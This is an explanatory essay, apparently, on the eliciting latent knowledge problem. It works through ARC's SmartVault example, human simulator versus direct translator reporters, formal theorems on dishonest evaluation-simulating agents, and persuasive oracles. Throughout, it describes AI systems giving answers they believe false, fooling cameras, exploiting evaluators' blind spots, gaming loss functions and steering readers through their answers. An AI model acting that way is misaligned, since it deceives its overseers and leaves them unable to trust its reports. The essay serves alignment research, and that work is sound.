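# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge and the problem of persuasive AI answers

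## Question-answering AI and the SmartVault example

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its evaluators cannot check. An evaluator, usually a person, labels or scores the system's answers during training. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a model represents internally but may not reveal in its outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. The problem is hard because a system that learns to answer questions from human labels may become what they called a "human simulator". Such a system works out what a person would believe from the visible evidence and gives that as its answer, even when its internal computation supports a different answer.

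The failure resembles an older worry that question-answering AI would give its users convincing answers instead of true ones. The two problems overlap, but giving an answer that matches what the evaluator already believes is different from changing what the evaluator believes, and a remedy for the first may not fix the second.

### The oracle proposal

In this literature, an oracle is an AI whose only intended output is answers to questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the term to Nick Bostrom. Oracles are appealing because people can think over an answer and decline to follow it, whereas an AI that runs machinery or trades on a market can do harm before anyone has looked at what it is doing. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles as a way to limit a superintelligent system and finds that even this narrow approach "presents considerable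 challenges". According to LessWrong, the paper's topics include physical confinement, which questions are safe to ask, and the oracle's potential for social engineering (manipulating the people who talk to it).

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against some people's belief that an oracle would need no goals because it would only answer questions. The system has to pick the few responses that answer the question out of all those it could produce, and to pick well it has to decide what to learn and how to reason. This is optimisation, a search that hits a small target in a large space, whether or not anyone calls the target a goal. People overlook it because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky also rejects the fallback of sealing the machine in a box so that it could affect the world only by talking, because "human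 beings are not secure systems".

His argument establishes that something must select the answers, but not what the selection favours, which is the source of the worry about persuasion. Suppose engineers ask an oracle whether a bridge design will stand, cannot check the answer themselves, and reward the oracle when the answer satisfies them. A correct answer with a clumsy explanation may score lower than a wrong one with a confident tone and a tidy diagram. Over many rounds, this kind of training favours whatever satisfies the engineers, and being correct helps an answer only to the extent that they can recognise it as correct. The result would be a persuasive oracle, meaning one trained to give answers that win the evaluator's approval, including by changing what the evaluator believes.

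Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) go further in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, writing that most oracles will have a motive to increase their influence on events and can do so by wording answers to steer the people who read them. A highly intelligent oracle might be very good at this. They propose two designs to limit that influence. One oracle chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it, and the other can transmit only a small amount of information. Their claim assumes a system that cares what happens after it answers, whereas the bridge case requires only that the system's score depend on the reader's reaction.

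Researchers still disagree about what AI should be trained to do. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of LawZero, proposes that developers train AI to model what is true, instead of training it to predict what a human would say or to produce responses that people would rate highly. He calls this design Scientist AI.

### The vault, the planner and the reporter

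Christiano and colleagues illustrate their version of the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has a vast array of sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A planner runs many candidate sequences through the predictor and executes the one whose forecast scores best. Human evaluators watch forecast videos and judge how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements so that the planner can score more plans than people could watch.

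Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are far too complicated, and evaluators can judge those only by the video at the end. A plan that protects the diamond and a plan that puts a picture of a diamond in front of the lens both end in a video of a diamond. Scott Alexander's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) uses the example of a thief who tapes a photograph over the camera. In his version, the AI learns by trial and error over simulated burglaries, and helping the thief with the tape gets as good a rating as catching him. ARC's planner uses search instead, but it ranks forecasts by how they look, so it also rates fooling the camera as highly as protecting the diamond. The AI doesn't need to be hostile towards the owner in either version.

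Christiano and colleagues support adding more cameras, which would help for a while, but they do not rely on them for two reasons. A sufficiently sophisticated plan may get round any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position. They also do not expect everyone to give up planners of this kind if these turn out to work very well.

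Their proposal is based on the idea that the predictor must already have the missing fact. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left with the real one, its computation has registered the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would have been different. So they add a reporter, a second output "head" on the same network, which developers train to answer questions. The reporter shares all the computation that the predictor uses to model what is happening. Evaluators ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject the plan if the answer is no, without needing to understand how the tampering works.

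A system that fools the camera could still reveal the deception, Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten, because its two heads can have different training objectives while drawing on the same internal state. A chess program can similarly have one head trained to make White win and another trained to make Black win. The reporter answers questions only about the predictor's state, and the problem is whether it learns to answer them truthfully.

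### One tampering case, two reporters

To show how a reporter could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows that show which quantities depend directly on which. Each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once someone sets the observed nodes to their observed values, the rules of probability give updated probabilities for all the others. This updating is called inference.

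"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the human evaluator also reasons with a Bayes net, but a different one from the predictor's. The predictor might have a node for every position in space, whose value is whatever is at that point, while the human has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

Under one possible plan, a robber slides a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the action sequence as given and infers the rest. It assigns a 98% probability to a screen covering the lens, 2% to the diamond being on its pedestal, and 99% to the camera showing a diamond. (These percentages are illustrative and do not come from ARC.) It therefore predicts a video of a diamond.

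**The direct translator** converts the predictor's nodes into the human's. To fill in the human node for the diamond's location, it finds the diamond's position in the predictor's net and checks which of the human's options covers that position. The position is inside the robber's pack, so the direct translator answers no when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

**The human simulator** takes only three things from the predictor: the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the forecast of the second part. It then runs inference in the human's net. Suppose that the human, who cannot make sense of the plan, would start with a 95% chance that the diamond survives it and a 0.1% chance that someone has covered the lens, and would treat the two as independent. The camera shows a diamond if the stone is there or if the screen is. Bayes' rule gives

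P(diamond present | video shows a diamond) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99995

and the human simulator answers yes. There is no slip in the arithmetic. A person who started from those beliefs and saw that video would conclude the same thing for the same reasons. The predictor's 98% for the screen played no part, because the human simulator never consulted that node.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish the direct translator, which reports what the human should believe, from the human simulator, which reports what the human would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two give the same answers wherever a person can tell what happened, so training on human labels may fail to separate them. If training produces the human simulator, the reporter adds no protection, because a plan that fools the camera will pass both the visual check and the question put to the reporter.

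Translation looks easy in this case because both nets can express a diamond at a position. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A predictor might have no node for "diamond" or even for "position". This is called ontology mismatch, and it would prevent anyone from writing down the conversion in advance.

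Real neural networks do not carry out tidy inference in a Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They still use such a predictor as a test case because they evaluate training strategies through a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely that world may be. A predictor that reasons by Bayes net, at least about some things, is logically and physically possible, so a strategy meant to work in every case has to handle it. Christiano and colleagues also expect, but do not prove, that a messier predictor would if anything make honest reporting harder. The test case can show that a training method comes with no guarantee, but not how likely a real system is to be a human simulator.

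### When an answer counts as a failure

Plenty of wrong answers are innocent. The predictor might be mistaken about the diamond, or the question might be vague. For the breaker to win a round, Christiano and colleagues require an argument for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
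- The answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete in the world and that the case is a central one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while it denies that the event took place.

The example of the robber's screen meets all three conditions. A model that can predict human sentences containing "diamond" and "still in the room" has what it needs to understand the question. The diamond has left the building, so the answer "yes" is clearly false. The model's prediction that the picture would look undisturbed depended on the screen.

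The third condition matters most, but Christiano and colleagues do not try to define it formally and instead offer informal signs that it is met. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and the model should predict well because of that tracking. Its prediction on this occasion should also be much more accurate in the actual world than the same prediction would have been if the false answer were true. Suppose a screen in front of the camera shows a still picture of the diamond, and the predictor forecasts a frozen image where a live view would show the light changing through the day. The forecast is accurate because the predictor has registered the screen, and it would have been wrong if the diamond had really been there in front of an uncovered lens. Where these signs leave room for doubt, human judgement decides. This is good enough for rejecting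 proposals, since the model's knowledge is hardly in dispute in the cases they discuss, but it would be a weak basis for certifying that a proposal had succeeded.

ARC's target for ELK is narrow elicitation, which requires right answers only to questions that already mean something to humans and have an unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this limit with Bob, a man whose brain contains tiny machines. When Bob is asked for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines tip him towards 7. A reporter that attributes the 7 to randomness has not failed, because the human had no fuller explanation in mind for it to contradict. Bob is then asked for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of his brain computes "Paris" and makes him say it. A reporter that says Bob answered because he learned it in school has failed, because humans do have an explanation of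 how people recall facts, and it is false in this case. The reporter need not describe the machines, only avoid endorsing the ordinary explanation when it is wrong.

Christiano and his co-authors think there is a good chance that this much would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are really safe and don't just look safe on camera, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. This depends on the explicit assumption that an AI can fairly easily keep humans safe and reasonably content while it pursues complicated plans for them.

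## Why training on human labels can select the human simulator

The obvious way to train the SmartVault's reporter is to start with easy questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI operating the vault, so people can work out everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people always notice. People label these cases with the right answers, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow its plans.

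This hope seems reasonable, because translating the predictor's understanding of the situation into human language may be the most natural way to answer a question. But a reporter that imitates the people who wrote the labels would do just as well in training as one that translates, and under some conditions better.

### Equal loss when every label is right

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers depart from the labels. The simplest loss counts the training questions on which the answer and the label differ. The human simulator runs the same reasoning that produced the labels, so if its copy of that reasoning is exact, its answers always match them. The direct translator reports what the predictor has registered, so its answer differs from the label whenever the predictor and the labeller disagree:

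loss of the human simulator = 0

loss of the direct translator = number of questions on which the predictor and the labeller disagree

If the predictor and the labeller are both right about every training case, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and both have zero loss. More data of the same kind will not separate them. The direct translator can match the human simulator's loss but cannot get a lower one, because the labels record human judgements, which are what the human simulator computes.

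When several models fit the training data equally well, the result of training depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to favor some of those models over others. The usual method is gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Many parameter settings can reach the same low loss, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on factors such as the network's design and any penalties the developers added.

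Inductive bias usually helps exclude bad reporters. Without it, nothing would rule out a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana". Christiano and colleagues expect realistic training methods to exclude that reporter because its exception is an arbitrary addition to a rule that already fits the data. The human simulator has no such addition. It is a complete procedure for answering questions, and it might even be simpler than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which of the two gradient descent would find, but they reject the training method because they have no argument that it would find the direct translator.

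### Systematic errors in the labels

The direct translator and the human simulator stop scoring equally once people make mistakes that the predictor does not. Suppose that labellers consistently mistake a good glass replica for the diamond, and that 50 of the 100,000 training cases contain such a replica. The predictor has detected the swap in all 50. The direct translator's answer, that the diamond is gone, is marked wrong each time, while the human simulator gets a perfect score by answering that the diamond is there. Each of those 50 cases pushes the reporter away from correct answers about replicas.

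In an earlier essay, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", Yudkowsky regarded this as the main obstacle. A person who labels examples is trying to point at something in the world, but the learner may instead learn about the person. Christiano and colleagues read him as tentatively optimistic about solving the problem for the machine learning of the time but as expecting trouble from sufficiently powerful AI. His reason is that the best possible way to predict the labels from the training cases "will always pass through User2", the person who provides the labels. A weak learner may not model User2 well enough to benefit, but a powerful one could learn all of User2's predictable quirks.

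*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay that responds to common misreadings of the ARC report, makes a similar point. A model trained on a perfect set of questions and answers would be more likely to learn to work out the answers than to predict what people think, because predicting people adds a step. But the more the data reflects human biases, the more likely the model is to learn to predict people.

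Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat label errors as a secondary problem. They think that developers have several promising ways to reduce or tolerate these errors, and that even perfect labels would leave the direct translator and the human simulator tied. They also expect that a learning method that favors the direct translator would still favor it despite a few bad labels. For instance, if a reporter could learn to be honest from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do no harm. But learning to be honest may take far more examples in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated compared with the predictor itself, and this would lower the tolerable error rate.

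This is a sensible order for research, because researchers can't tell how clean the labels must be until they know how strong the preference is. But it is a less useful guide to what would go wrong first in practice. Real labellers make predictable mistakes, and in those cases the human simulator has a lower loss whatever the learner's inductive bias.

### Which reporter is simpler

Many learning methods favour simple models, so simplicity could determine which of the two training selects. This seems at first to favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world and a way of drawing inferences in it. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's model, and can leave out how those concepts relate to one another.

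According to Christiano and colleagues, the complexity of the human simulator depends on the human's model, which stays the same size however powerful the AI becomes, while the complexity of the direct translator depends on the predictor's model, which can keep growing. For example, someone might ask how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, finding the people is fairly easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, each further layer makes the translation longer. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of layers, but they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have the same effect.

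They work through a more precise version in the Game of Life, an imaginary world that the mathematician John Conway devised. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and it changes in steps according to fixed rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The people in ARC's version cannot see individual cells and know nothing about the rules that govern them. They see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they infer from changes in these totals that the world contains various kinds of object. An object of type D, for example, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. They have also learned that a confused "active" region emits a D on 2% of steps.

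The predictor does know those rules. It considers possible histories of the entire grid, discards any that conflict with the observations so far, and uses the rest to forecast the next observations. Someone then asks for the probability that a D will be at a given place and time.

The direct translator has a dictionary that gives the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. It looks up D, searches the predictor's histories for that pattern at the right place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator works out what totals a person would see in each history, without looking for the pattern. It then infers which objects the person would believe in from those totals, and reports the probability the person would give to a D.

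Christiano and colleagues assume that the other steps add little, so they compare only the dictionary with the human's knowledge of how objects behave. A dictionary entry for a five-cell object is short. If a D had five million cells, the entry would have to specify all of them, but people would still need to know only that it moves diagonally. The dictionary's length grows in proportion to the size of the objects, while the human's rules grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler. It can also be faster, because the direct translator has to check every cell in a pattern, while people use coarser observations.

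The example shows that an honest reporter can be more complicated than the human simulator even where everyone agrees what an honest answer would be. This result depends on the patterns being hard to compress. A five-million-cell object that repeats one small motif might have a very short dictionary entry, and the direct translator could then be the simpler reporter. Real human knowledge is also much richer than a short table of object types, so imitating it takes a more complex reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore claim only that the human simulator could be simpler for some predictors. Developers could penalise complexity, but this would favour the human simulator if it is the simpler reporter.

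### When the predictor already models people

The human simulator may not need its own model of human reasoning, because the predictor may already contain one. To forecast video of a world with people in it, a system has to anticipate what they will do and say, which is easier if it represents what they believe. The reporter could reuse that part of the predictor's computation. This is called the weight-sharing variant of the problem because the predictor and the reporter share weights, or parameters. Christiano and colleagues think that such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the two together.

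A reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people could simulate a human with very little computation. It would only have to find where the predictor represents what a person would conclude and read off the result. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* raises this possibility as a separate obstacle, since the predictor's representation of what people think may be easier to translate than its representation of what is actually happening.

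Christiano had this variant in mind when he first wrote about the problem, but he and his co-authors no longer treat it as the central case. If developers stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the reporter could still learn its own, and doing so might still be simpler than honest translation. The more general argument also applies to predictors that contain no model of people. Christiano and colleagues have considered whether weight sharing might instead make the problem easier, but they expect any benefit to cancel out, leaving the same comparison between simulating a human and translating honestly.

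Their reasons suit a search for a method that always works. But for AI systems that learn from human writing, weight sharing looks like the most direct route to a human simulator, because these systems first learn to predict what people would say. Christiano and colleagues themselves worry that as language models become harder to understand, it will be less and less clear whether a model is using words to explain its own beliefs or only predicting what a person would say.

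### Truthful, honest and evaluation-simulating agents

The argument so far rests on examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it mathematically and proves two theorems about it. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents an agent's choice, and a utility node represents the score the agent receives. An arrow from another node into a decision node means the agent can see that node's value when it chooses.

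One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody records it, so it is a latent variable for the developers. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the score, because developers cannot base their feedback on something they do not observe. The AI may still be able to infer sunshine from the reports, and it might do so better than the developers could.

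The diagrams also represent changes in the environment, such as a wind gauge that jams and always reads zero. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it responds to every such change in the way that maximizes its score. If its score depends on the real wind, a robustly capable agent ignores the jammed gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

Two definitions do most of the work. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in the question. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

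honest answer = the value y with the highest P(Y = y | what the agent observes), according to the agent's own model

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Another wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest, but neither is truthful, because the first lacks information and the second has a poor model of the world.

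Developers cannot usually inspect an agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. This gives the agent an incentive to say what it believes, because when it is unsure of the truth, its best guess earns the highest expected reward. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently informed and capable agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. But their theorems show that rewarding answers in training can go wrong when the evaluator makes mistakes.

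In this example, an agent judges whether code is correct. Let Y be whether the code is actually correct, E a human engineer's verdict, and D the agent's answer. The agent scores 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. This is a broader name for ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator could also be another AI or an automatic test.

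### Learnable mistakes make honesty a losing strategy

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

Suppose, for example, that the engineer tends to miss bugs that appear only when two processes run in an unlucky order. The agent sees code that may have such a bug, and infers a 90% probability that the code is faulty but an 80% probability that the engineer will pass it. Answering "correct" has an expected score of 0.8 and answering "incorrect" 0.2, so an agent that maximises its score answers "correct".

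So the best-scoring answer is probably false, but the proof also has to show that the agent believes otherwise. For this, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem by two of their co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under every change to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. A robustly capable agent therefore believes that the code is probably faulty, and its answer contradicts what it believes.

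Random mistakes do not have this effect. Suppose the engineer can spot these bugs but accidentally enters the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If code has a 90% probability of being faulty, the engineer will label it "incorrect" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer still has the higher expected score. The effect depends on whether the agent can predict the errors, which is also why Yudkowsky expected the problem to get worse as AI became more powerful.

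The guarantee in Theorem 5.1 applies to ideal agents. No real system responds perfectly to every possible change, and one that had not noticed the engineer's blind spot might keep reporting the bugs. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers do not affect the evaluator. In practice, a system that gets better at maximising its score will become less honest on questions that fall within an evaluator's predictable blind spots.

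### Perfect feedback does not rule out the evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent even if the engineer judges every training example correctly. The theorem assumes that the engineer would misjudge some code outside the training set, such as code that an adversary wrote to hide subtle failures. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training.

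The proof compares two ways of scoring the same answers. One gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and the other gives a point for matching the engineer. In training, the engineer is always right, so both reward the same behaviour. An agent that has learned to match the engineer everywhere gets a perfect score in training under either rule, so an indifferent training strategy might produce it. When the agent meets the adversary's code, the engineer's verdict differs from the truth, and the agent gives the engineer's verdict. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one in training.

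If the training method is indifferent between perfect scorers, it might return any of them, including the evaluation simulator. The theorem proves that the evaluation simulator is a perfect scorer, so developers cannot eliminate it by giving more accurate feedback on the same kinds of example. They would need an evaluator who was also right in the new situations, or a training strategy that favoured honest agents for some reason other than their answers in training.

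The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a certain class of methods cannot guarantee honesty, but not how likely those methods are to fail. An indifferent strategy in this sense might produce honest agents 99 times out of 100 without the developers being able to prove it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some people expect this kind of luck, with training on easy questions leading in practice to honest answers to hard ones, and Theorem 5.2 does not refute that view.

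Friedl and colleagues explain why economists' methods for rewarding honesty do not solve this problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object, so every honest bid has its reward. An AI in use receives no reward for its answers, so developers need it to have become honest in a way that carries over to unrewarded questions. Similar schemes for rewarding accurate forecasts depend on knowing how the event turned out, and developers lack this information about a latent variable.

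Friedl and colleagues list several simplifications. They consider only questions about the values of variables, not questions about what causes what. They assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them, which rules out ontology mismatch. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information. Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier, so relaxing them seems unlikely to restore a guarantee of honesty. But the theorems do not address ARC's claim that the human simulator may be simpler, because that claim depends on differences between human and machine concepts, which the assumptions remove.

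### Ambiguous questions

Training never settled whether "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is about the diamond or about what a viewer would conclude, because every label is consistent with both meanings. A defender of the human simulator could therefore say that it may be answering the second question correctly, even though people meant to ask the first.

The formal model removes this ambiguity by assuming that each question refers to one variable and that the agent knows which one. Theorem 5.2 still holds, so the failure does not depend on the agent misunderstanding the question. An agent can know exactly what the engineer is asking about the code and still have learned to give the answer the engineer would give.

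In less simplified cases, a capable model has evidence besides the labels about what people mean. If asked whether they cared about the diamond or only about how the video looked, the labellers would say the diamond. A model that could predict that reply would meet ARC's test for understanding the question, but training on the labels alone does not make the reporter use that understanding.

The objection does succeed where the human concept is faulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu, and who question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should perhaps say that miasma was present, since something real is causing the pattern people use the word to describe, but it should not say so if someone poisoned the guests. The concept is too confused to make either answer clearly right, and Christiano and colleagues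 would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of ELK. Friedl and colleagues likewise ask what an honest answer would be when a question corresponds to nothing in the AI's model. Questions about missing diamonds or faulty code do not raise this difficulty.

### Unpredictable people

Another objection is that imitating people would seem to take far more computation than reporting a fact the predictor has already worked out. People are moody and inconsistent, they disagree with one another, and psychologists struggle to predict them.

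Much of that unpredictability does not matter for training, however, because the human simulator only has to reproduce the regular part of human judgement. The labels cover easy questions on which people are confident, and most people would give the same answers whatever their mood. When someone answers at random, neither the human simulator nor the direct translator can match the label, so neither gains an advantage.

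*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* calls the name "human simulator" misleading because the reporter doesn't have to imitate anyone in particular. It need not aim to please people or predict them explicitly. It may have learned to work out answers from the predicted video, roughly as a person would, because this was easier than finding them inside a huge and unfamiliar predictor. On this account, the danger is that the reporter ignores the predictor, so its answers will be unreliable on any question too hard for the kind of reasoning it learned in training.

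The objection still has some force, because human reasoning may be hard to reproduce, and translation could well be easier for a small predictor with familiar concepts. ARC's argument applies only if the predictor is large or strange enough that translation is harder than imitating people, or if the predictor already models people and the reporter can reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues do not estimate when this would happen. They do suggest, as a caricature, that a method that worked for tidy Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for a messy real system of up to a trillion, because most of the real system's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. The difficulty of imitating people may therefore delay the problem considerably, but it does not prevent it.

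## How predicting human belief relates to persuading humans

A human simulator predicts what people believe, but unlike a persuasive oracle, it does not convince them of anything. The two can be confused because both give answers that satisfy the evaluator, even when those answers are false. Alexander moves from one to the other in a single essay on Astral Codex Ten. He first describes a language model that learns to "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth", and later a security system that learns to "try to convince humans that the diamond is safe".

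Christiano and colleagues also come close to equating predicting human belief with persuading humans. They write that the human simulator treats each input separately and tries to give the "most convincing-to-a-human answers" it can. This is accurate if a convincing answer is one that a person would agree with anyway. If it is one that changes a doubtful person's mind, the description fits a persuasive oracle better. Which meaning applies depends mainly on whether the evaluator reaches a verdict before or after reading the answer.

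### Three rules for choosing an answer

A reporter that has to say whether the diamond is still on the pedestal could follow any of these rules:

- Translation rule: give the answer that the predictor's own state supports, put into human concepts.
- Belief rule: give the answer that a person would reach from the observations.
- Approval rule: give the answer with the highest expected approval once the evaluator has read it.

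The direct translator follows the translation rule, the human simulator follows the belief rule, and a persuasive oracle follows the approval rule.

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the belief rule as a formula. An idealised person considers every possible history of the world, keeps those that would have produced the observations, and answers from the probabilities that remain:

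HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observed, s is a possible history, and O(s) is what the person would observe in that history. The formula has no term for the AI's answer, because the person's belief depends only on the observations.

In the same style, the approval rule is

chosen answer = the answer a with the highest P(evaluator approves a | evaluator has observed ω and read a)

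The evaluator now judges the AI's answer using evidence that includes the answer itself.

In the robber's screen case, the translation rule gives "no" and the belief rule gives "yes". The approval rule could give either, depending on what else the reporter may say. "No, and you can see the edge of the screen in the top left corner" might win more approval than a bare "yes", but so might "yes, and the flicker you noticed was a passing lorry".

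### Verdicts that come before the answer

In label imitation, a person labels each case without seeing the AI's answer, and training scores the AI on whether it gives the same label. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the system's output cannot affect labels that people produce independently of it. ARC's basic method for training the reporter uses label imitation.

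Under label imitation, the approval rule and the belief rule choose the same answer. Let V be the evaluator's verdict, and let an answer score 1 if it matches V and 0 otherwise. An answer's expected score is the probability that V equals it, so the best answer is the most probable verdict, which is what the human simulator outputs. Persuasion cannot raise the score when the reporter may say only "yes" or "no" and the label has already been recorded.

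The timing of the verdict matters more here than the length of the answer. If the evaluator reads the answer first and trusts the reporter, even a bare "no" is evidence and may change the verdict. Armstrong and O'Rourke state a condition that helps to show when this makes a difference. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best when the oracle says nothing is also the answer that scores best when people hear it. They had forecasts in mind, such as which share price will rise most, where announcing the answer can move the price. Applied to an evaluator's verdict, the condition becomes

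the a with the highest P(V = a | no answer read) = the a with the highest P(V = a | evaluator has read a)

The left side is the belief rule and the right side is the approval rule. The condition allows the answer to influence the evaluator, as long as the same answer still scores best. Suppose that 70% of evaluators would say "yes" if they had read nothing. If 90% agree with "yes" after reading it and 60% agree with "no" after reading it, both answers have changed some people's minds, but both rules still choose "yes". If the reporter can attach a reason to "no" that raises agreement to 95%, the approval rule chooses "no" while the belief rule still chooses "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke regard a question as worst suited to an oracle when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

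Label imitation is harder to sustain when answers are sentences. A comment on another Alignment Forum post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, points out that many different strings of text can correctly answer a question, and the AI has to produce the one a human would have written. This rewards a detailed model of how people think. The original poster replies that developers could stop rewarding imitation and penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, though he expects this to have problems too. That would replace imitation with approval training, in which the evaluator reads the model's answer before scoring it, so the reporter's words can affect the score.

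The same post connects the human simulator to the persuasive oracle through what it calls the "instrumental policy", the general habit of gaming the loss function. If developers replaced label imitation with a different loss, the system might learn to do whatever lowers that one. An instrumental policy predicts the label when it is trained to imitate labels, but when it is trained on approval, it looks for the answer that people will approve of after reading it. So the same disposition could produce human-simulator behaviour in one training scheme and persuasion in another.

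A human simulator need not have this disposition. Everitt and colleagues note that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answers did not affect the labels, even after deployment, when they may. A reporter that had learned only the belief rule would therefore not start persuading people once they read its answers, but one that had learned the instrumental policy might, if it treated its users' reactions as its new score. Developers could not use the answers in training to distinguish the two reporters, because under label imitation those answers are identical.

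### Answers that change the verdict

When the evaluator reads an answer before judging it, the answer can help cause the verdict that rewards it. Oracles that forecast events have a similar problem. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, investors panic, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets a perfect score for accuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that the danger grows with the oracle's freedom to choose its wording, since some phrasings are more likely than others to make the prediction come true.

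Armstrong and O'Rourke put numbers on this effect in a small simulation with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns a fixed profit. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. A company that would have earned 6 by itself earns 7.8 when the public forecast is 6, so the forecast is wrong. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, because

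0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

An oracle scored on its public forecasts would get its best score by announcing 10.5, which is correct only because the oracle announced it. Armstrong and O'Rourke scored their oracle only on forecasts that nobody saw. It learned to predict what would happen without its influence, so its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on public ones.

Unlike a self-fulfilling forecast, which ends up true, a false answer about the diamond stays false even if it persuades the evaluator, because changing the evaluator's mind doesn't return the diamond to its pedestal.

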